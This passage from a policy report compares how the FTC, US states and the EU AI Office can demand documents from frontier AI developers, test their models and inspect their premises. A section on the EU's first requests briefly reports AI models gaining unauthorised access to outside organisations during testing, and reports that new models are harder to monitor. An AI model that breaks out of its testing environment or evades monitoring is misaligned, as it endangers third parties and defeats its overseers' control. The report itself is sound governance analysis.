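The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has no general power to enter and search a company and relies instead on two kinds of written demand. A civil investigative demand can require a company under investigation to provide documents, written answers and testimony under oath. An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires a company to file a special report, even if the FTC does not suspect it of wrongdoing. According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC usually sends these orders to five to ten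 companies to study a market. Companies can contest either kind of demand, and if they refuse to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

In July 2023 news emerged that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* notes that much of it concerned marketing. The FTC asked for OpenAI's public claims about its products' accuracy and capabilities, its disclosures about their risks, and its research into what consumers understood. This emphasis follows from the law, which prohibits deceiving customers, so the FTC has less to check when a developer says little about its safety testing.

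The FTC used section 6(b) in January 2024 to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and published a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of chatbots on children. They had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. In the published order, the FTC asks how each company monitors for harm "before and after deployment". The FTC can also use the answers in enforcement cases, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). At that time it was still investigating OpenAI, more than two years after the first demand.

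State attorneys general can issue subpoenas or civil investigative demands under their states' consumer protection laws. In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas sent demands to Meta and Character.AI, which he accused of presenting chatbots as mental health services. If a state sues, its lawyers can demand more documents and question witnesses under oath. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in November 2026, alleging that Grok's developers had deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report.

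The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a different source of influence over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and a charity controlled the company. In October 2025 they agreed, on conditions, not to oppose its restructuring. Delaware's terms allow a safety committee of the nonprofit's board to halt the release of a model. They obtained this without an AI safety statute, but only because OpenAI needed their cooperation, and most developers are not controlled by a charity.

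### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man fined $100 for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. The Court held that officials need a warrant to enter areas of a business that are closed to the public without consent.

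This warrant is easier to get than a police search warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector had tried to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that nobody had complained about. The Court again required a warrant, but said the inspector's agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan. The agency could also apply without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

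The Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the trade that the government will inspect them. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned police officers who searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen car parts. The Court upheld the search and set out three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business in this way:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
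- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work;
- the law is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant, which means telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels. A city ordinance had made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest records on demand. The Court struck it down because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. It added that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

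Demands for documents face a much lower standard. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Court said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. The lower standard makes sense because the company searches its own files and can challenge the demand in court before it hands anything over.

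Such a broad power can be abused for political ends. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, after finding that the FTC was probably retaliating against the group for its journalism. An AI developer that had clashed with the government might make a similar argument, sometimes correctly.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

If frontier AI counted as a closely regulated industry, Congress could let inspectors enter a developer's offices without a warrant, as long as the law met the *Burger* conditions. The first argument for counting it as one is the danger it could pose. In *Patel* the Court contrasted hotels with the four recognised industries, which pose a clear and significant risk to the public. Developers themselves warn that their models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, so they would struggle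 to deny that the government has a substantial interest in regulating them.

The AI industry's newness does not necessarily rule out inspections without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld such inspections of mines. It observed that a rule based only on how long an industry has been regulated would be absurd, because it would prevent warrantless inspections in new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

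But nuclear power was already under detailed federal regulation in 1981, and frontier AI is not. Developers need no federal licence, and the state laws that apply to them mostly concern transparency and reporting. The Court did not consider hotels closely regulated, even though they had to have licences, collect taxes and meet hygiene standards. Congress could not easily make frontier AI a closely regulated industry by passing an inspection law alone. If a right to inspect were enough, the exception would cover any business that Congress chose to inspect.

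The necessity requirement is also hard to meet. Junkyards can dispose of stolen parts quickly, so inspectors need to arrive without warning. AI companies can delete messages even faster, but an agency could get a warrant without telling the company, or order the company to preserve the messages while a court considered its objections. The government would have to explain why those methods were inadequate.

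Under current law, the argument against the exception is stronger. It would weaken if Congress created a licensing system with detailed safety rules and regular inspections, like the one for reactors. Until then, losing the argument would do fairly little harm, because an inspectorate with a neutral schedule, such as one visit to every frontier developer each year, should get warrants without much trouble and could obtain most of the records it needs by written request. A bill that relied on entry without a warrant would invite years of litigation for a modest gain in speed.

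### The release-decision case

Each of these regulators could investigate the developer only if the case had a connection to the law it enforces. The fact that managers cut safety tests short and overruled the safety lead would not be enough by itself.

Suppose one of the missing tests checked whether the model revealed personal data from its training. If the ICO suspected a breach, it could demand the messages and test records and compel all three employees to answer questions, even if the safety lead had left. With a warrant, its officers could operate and test the company's equipment, which arguably includes running the model. But they would have to find that equipment in Britain, and they would have no reason to complete a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

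If the model ran in ChatGPT, the European Commission could use the Digital Services Act to copy the records, question staff on site and demand access to the algorithms, with experts to help. An inspector would then have a claim to all four kinds of evidence, provided the missing tests concerned risks the Act covers. The Commission could fine the company up to 1% of its turnover for refusing. The company might argue, as Nuctech did, that inspectors in Europe cannot demand files from a parent company abroad.

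The FTC would need a reason to suspect deception, such as a public statement that the model had passed every planned test. If the company had said nothing in public about its testing, the FTC might have no case to investigate. With grounds for suspicion, it could demand the messages and test records and question the three employees under oath, though they could bring lawyers. It would have no clear right to run the missing tests itself. A state attorney general would be in a similar position. The company could contest the demand, and customers might have been using the model for months by the time a court enforced it.

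## What the EU AI Act lets officials demand

Unlike the laws in the previous section, which were written for other purposes, the EU AI Act contains powers designed for AI models. The European Commission can demand a developer's safety documents and examine its models, including their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It cannot use these powers to enter the developer's offices or make an engineer answer questions. The Act does let officials enter when they are checking an AI system, meaning a product that people use, such as a chatbot.

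### Models and systems

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. It classes the most capable of these as having systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers, which it calls providers. Officials' powers depend on whether they are investigating a model or a system that runs on it, though the same engineers may work on both. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

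Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, and it entrusts this work to its AI Office. A national authority worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this arrangement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection enforcement, which the EU splits among 27 countries.

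The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A week before the enforcement powers began, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, but gave the AI Office new powers to inspect some systems.

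### Requests for information

The AI Office prefers to begin by talking to developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used when those dialogues are not enough. Article 91 provides for a similar "structured dialogue" before a formal request. It does not oblige a developer to take part, though one that declined could expect a formal request soon afterwards.

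*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep. For any general-purpose model, these include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission can also request "any additional information" that it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. For an inquiry into safety culture, this power matters more than access to official documentation, which staff write knowing that a regulator may read it. Messages about a disputed test could qualify, but the Commission would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance with the Act. That condition is stricter than the Care Quality Commission's "necessary or expedient".

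When the Commission requests information from a developer, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline, and warn the developer about fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request.

As with the written demands in earlier sections, the developer searches its own files. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Article 91 gives the Commission no express power to order a developer to preserve records, so a careful official would ask for the messages before the company deleted them on its routine schedule.

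### Testing the model

Article 92 gives the AI Office a legal right to test a model. The Care Quality Commission has no such right, and the UK AI Security Institute can test models only by agreement. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a developer has complied with the Act if the developer's answers to information requests were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

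The Act itself mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". Source code alone would not tell an evaluator much about a modern AI model, because most of its behaviour comes from the weights. The Commission filled this gap in its implementing rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. Under these rules, it can request access to:

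- the model's weights and source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- the state of the system while it runs, with the ability to change it;
- anything else about the model that the developer's own employees can reach.

The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the means of access and the deadline. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for evaluators to finish their tests. The developer must not impose any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

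The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging what evaluators do with the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. If a developer could read the evaluators' questions, it could train the model to answer those questions better without making it safer. A developer might object that unlogged access to its weights makes theft harder to detect. The objection is reasonable, since the Commission itself has been asking developers how they prevent theft. Evaluators could partly address this concern by working on the developer's machines and keeping a separate log that the developer cannot read.

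The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts between them during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto, unlike in agreements where companies choose their assessors. It may be hard to find people who qualify, because many of the organisations best able to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them. The rules do not ban every expert who has had such a contract, so the Commission has room for judgement.

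An expert who evaluates a model must keep the developer's secrets and maintain proper security. The rules do not give the developer a right to edit the findings. They also do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so the public may never learn the result.

### Measures and safeguards

If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer fix it. The Commission can request that the developer comply with a neglected duty, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one. A developer that ignores a request can be fined.

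The developer can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these binding and end the matter, much as it settles competition cases. For example, a developer might promise to finish its tests before releasing any further version. Commitments save years of litigation, but they are only useful if they are specific enough for someone to notice a breach.

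The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on the initial evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. A court might have to decide whether the Commission was entitled to give itself this power. The Act authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a developer could argue that an order to withhold a model is neither.

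Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020. Officials must give reasons for a decision and explain how to challenge it. Before deciding, they must give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. If the Commission plans to impose a fine, the implementing rules require it to send its preliminary findings first and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

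At that stage the developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed, and a small number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's whole file. This could be uncomfortable for an employee who secretly gave the Commission information, but in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosing it would do too much harm to the person who supplied it.

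The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A frontier developer will have replaced the model many times by then, so a fine imposed near the limit would punish the company without making the model safer.

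### The fine for refusing

Sources disagree about what a developer risks by refusing to cooperate. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of annual turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model. The official text contains no such tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for any of the following:

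- breaking the Act's rules on models;
- failing to comply with an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The lower figures match Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information about AI systems. For models, the maximum fine is the same for hiding evidence as for the breach the evidence would prove. This removes the incentive, present in competition inspections, to keep records hidden and pay a smaller fine.

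The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

The Commission's powers are weakest after it has imposed a fine. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty" payments when it explains how to calculate an amount, but it does not clearly give the Commission the power to charge a model developer for each day it refuses to comply. If a developer paid the fine and still refused access, the Commission would probably have to start a new case or restrict the model. A restriction would be the greater threat to a company that depends on European customers.

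### Entry and interviews

None of these articles lets an official enter a building, seal a room or summon an employee to an interview. The company has the duty to answer, and people authorised to represent it must supply what the Commission asks for. If the Commission wrote to ask why a test stopped early, the company would have to answer, but its legal team could draft the answer without the engineer who stopped the test speaking to an official.

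Article 92 comes closest to an inquiry into how a company makes decisions. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about the model's internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures". An experienced official could learn a good deal from this dialogue, especially by asking to speak to the people who ran the tests, though the company would decide who attended.

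Under the implementing rules, the right to access the computers that host a model concerns technical access, which evaluators can often have remotely, and does not imply a right to visit the computers. If a security guard turned officials away from a data centre, they could report the company for failing to provide access, but the rules do not entitle them to call the police and go in.

### Inspecting AI systems

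Officials have much more familiar inspection powers over AI systems. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires governments to let these authorities make unannounced on-site inspections, enter business premises and demand documents. The authorities can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works.

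For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the AI Act also allows the authorities full access to the developer's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can see source code only if they need it to check the system against the Act's requirements and have exhausted their other checks or found them insufficient. These requirements do not apply until December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment, and August 2028 for those in regulated products such as lifts, so national officials will have little occasion to use the source-code power before then.

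Under *Article 75* of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office replaces national authorities as the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude apps. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on one of these models, a national authority still supervises that tool. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must send whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

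A new Article 75a sets out how the AI Office inspects these systems. Its officials may enter any of the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, and seal rooms and files during the inspection. They may also ask staff to explain facts or documents and record the answers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared an earlier draft, negotiated by member states, to the inspection powers in competition law. The final version closely resembles those powers, including the provision for national police to help if a company obstructs an inspection and the narrow limits on what a national judge may review.

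Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can also order a company to keep documents and data. It has no express power to do this in a model investigation. If the company refuses an inspection or gives incomplete answers during one, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides for penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the violation continues. The table compares the two sets of powers.

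| Power | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, if needed to assess compliance | Yes, by formal decision |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order records kept | No express power | Yes |
| Test the technology | Yes, including the weights | Access to the system, with explanations |
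| Maximum fine for refusing | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalties | No clear power | Yes |
| Remove from the market | Yes | Yes |

The division is odd, because the rules on models cover the most serious risks but provide no way to inspect the company's offices. One explanation is that the Omnibus gave the AI Office the work of national authorities, which already had inspection powers over products, while no national authority had ever supervised models. Legislators also had a practical reason to concentrate on technical access, since a visit to an office in Dublin reveals little about a model trained in California.

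The AI Office could not use an inspection of ChatGPT as a pretext to investigate the safety of GPT models. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and the inspection must concern a rule on AI systems. In late 2026, those rules mainly prohibit certain uses of AI, such as generating sexual images of people without their consent, and require companies to tell users when they are interacting with AI or viewing content it made. Failing to test whether a model could help with biological weapons would not breach either kind of rule.

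Evidence found during a genuine inspection might also be usable in a case about a company's models. Article 75a limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are in the same regulation. If inspectors checking a chatbot's labels came across messages about an abandoned safety test, the Commission could argue for using them in a model case. Using evidence from an inspection under the Digital Services Act would be harder, because the Omnibus's preamble allows officials to use information from one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

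### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with systemic risk but does not specify who should conduct the evaluations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, provides much of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Christoph.

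Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked for evaluators early and publicly but found none who qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

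Evaluators should have enough access, information and time to do the work properly. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time, which is far longer than the UK AI Security Institute has sometimes had. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, which should include any available reports by outside evaluators or explain why there were none. Officials can compare this report with the company's answers to later questions.

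The Code also briefly covers safety culture. Signatories promise to promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risks, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. However, the outside evaluators study the model, and the Code does not entitle them to read staff messages or attend the meeting where managers approve a release. The developer also chooses the evaluators.

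Signing is voluntary, and breaking a promise in the Code is not in itself an offence. The Omnibus's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. But the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, and it has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. A developer that refuses to sign must show that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

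The main objection to this arrangement is that much of it depends on what developers report about themselves. In November 2026 three European nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in a letter for the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results and how much computing power they use. Several researchers and two members of the European Parliament also supported the letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Verification takes staff, and Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models as small. An earlier report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

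### Reaching a company in California

The Act's rules on models cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The Commission can send its request to the representative, who passes it to the company and can supply the answer.

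The Commission can use these powers without sending officials across the Atlantic, because the developer's staff in California find the documents and send them to Brussels. If the Commission wants to test the model, the staff open a connection to it or prepare a secure machine. The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so it cannot argue, as Nuctech did, that the files belong to a parent company abroad.

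A company that refuses to comply is harder to deal with. The Commission has no right to enter an office in San Francisco, and an American court might well decline to collect a European fine. Courts in the member states would enforce the fine against the company's bank accounts and other property in Europe. The Commission could also stop the model from being sold in the EU, which would hurt most developers but not one that had already decided to leave.

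The US government might also use export controls to forbid a developer to give its weights to foreign officials. The Commission could reduce this risk by running its tests on the developer's computers in the United States, so that the weights never leave the country.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents model developers in the EU. The Office also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their duties to evaluate and secure those models.

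Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

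Separately from these safety questions, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, Euractiv reported. It had approached companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some accounts mix up the two groups and give the impression that more than 30 developers had to answer the safety questions.

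Mätzler notes that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but must tell the truth if it replies. Article 91 does not separate simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. Euractiv nevertheless reported that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence. The Commission may have chosen this gentler procedure, but a developer would be unwise to treat a request as optional because of its heading.

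A second round followed the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

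By 12 October the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It asked because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is a small example of what a legal power adds to voluntary disclosure. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

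OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the answers and had so far sent only requests for information (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its strongest power, which is to demand access to a model under Article 92.

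Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. But the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission could argue that a company whose models escape during testing has not done this properly. Its argument would be stronger if the model was already on the market, or if the company later released it without dealing with the cause. If the exemption ruled out this argument entirely, the Act would do little about accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

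### The release-decision case

Suppose the developer whose managers cut the tests short had released its model in the EU, and the model counted as having systemic risk. The developer could not rely on the research exemption as easily as OpenAI and Anthropic might, because its model was on the market.

Because the Act requires the company to evaluate the model, the Commission could use Article 91 to request the test records, including plans for unfinished tests. It could also request the messages in which staff argued about the release. The company might object that it could demonstrate compliance without the messages, but the Commission would have a strong counterargument if they showed why the tests had stopped. If the company had signed the Code, officials could also compare the records with the model report it had sent them. The company could be fined as much for leaving the unfinished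 tests out of its reply as for failing to complete them.

The interviews would be the weakest part of the investigation. None of the three people (the safety lead, the engineer and the executive) would have to speak to the Commission, and the company could send others to a structured dialogue. The safety lead could approach officials directly through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, but European law might not protect an employee in California from dismissal.

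The Commission's best option would be to test the model directly. It could demand access if the company's answers were insufficient or if the Commission was investigating a systemic risk. Its experts could then run the missing tests with access to the weights and with the company's logging switched off, even if the company did not admit that the tests mattered. If the results were alarming, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model. In an urgent case, it could try to order the withdrawal before opening proceedings.

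If the AI Office also suspected that the company's chatbot broke the Act's rules on AI systems, it could inspect the company's Dublin office and question the staff there. The three employees who knew most about the release would probably be in San Francisco, where the AI Office's inspectors have no right of entry.

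## State frontier-model laws in the United States, 2024 to 2026

American states have required much less of frontier developers than the EU has. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, which rely mainly on what developers publish or report. Unlike the EU AI Act, none of these laws gives officials a right to test a model. An earlier California bill would have given the state access to more documents.

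### SB 1047 and the turn to disclosure

Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in 2024, mainly concerned models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor any unredacted material the audit required. The public would have seen a redacted version of the auditor's report, while the attorney general could have asked for the full report and read the developer's full safety protocol.

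Developers would have had to keep the protocol and audit reports for as long as the model was available, plus five years. They would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. An investigator who arrived months after a release could have used those records to find out what staff had tested.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics also disliked the fixed threshold, which might eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, dangerous ones. Developers and investors had opposed liability for harm most strongly. Few of these objections concerned the auditing and record-keeping clauses, but the veto blocked those too.

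Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". Lawmakers were more willing to trust developers than to require verification. The Carnegie Endowment found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. Transparency requirements were easier to pass because the largest developers had already promised, at Seoul, to publish safety frameworks. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

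### What developers must disclose and keep

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect a year later, although some of the main duties in Illinois start only in 2028.

The three laws share much of their wording. They define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that critics attacked in SB 1047. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without being subject to most of the duties.

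Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house (Inside Global Tech, 2025). With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

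Developers may redact what they publish to protect, for example, trade secrets or security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted original for five years. SB 53 and the Illinois Act require developers to keep these originals but do not expressly give any official the right to read them.

In California, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials can at least learn from this that a company has powerful models it has not released. But the company writes the summary, and the agency has no express right to see the underlying assessment.

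Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

### New York's new office

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law. It would have required developers to undergo an annual independent audit and to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

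The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, has no audit requirement. According to AI Law Wiki, it also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

In return, the Act gives New York a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will make rules and receive developers' reports, which MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes will no longer go to the attorney general. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both the office and the attorney general can enforce parts of the Act.

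The department already examines banks, so it has staff who know how to question a company about its records. But the RAISE Act requires developers to file reports without making them subject to the department's examinations. The office can adopt the rules it needs to implement the Act, as IRMI, an insurance research firm, explains. It could probably use those rules to demand more detailed reports, but a rule letting its staff enter a developer's offices would invite a lawsuit, because the legislature never granted a power of entry.

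The department's connections may also be useful to other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing confidential safety reports to them through a platform that financial regulators already use. Most states have few staff who could interpret such a report, so sharing the work makes sense.

### The Illinois audit

A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had dropped the idea. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on safety frameworks and transparency.

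The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. However, the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. These materials could include staff messages if the auditor needed them to check whether the company had followed its framework. The Act does not mention interviews or access to models. It lets the company insist that the auditor read the material on the company's premises and take no notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who has to compare thousands of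 messages from memory will miss things.

In the report, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements and explain why it happened. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough authority. Among American frontier laws, this requirement is the closest to the Care Quality Commission's question about whether an organisation is well led.

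The audit's main weakness is that it measures developers largely against their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore relax a testing rule, release a model and explain the change several weeks later.

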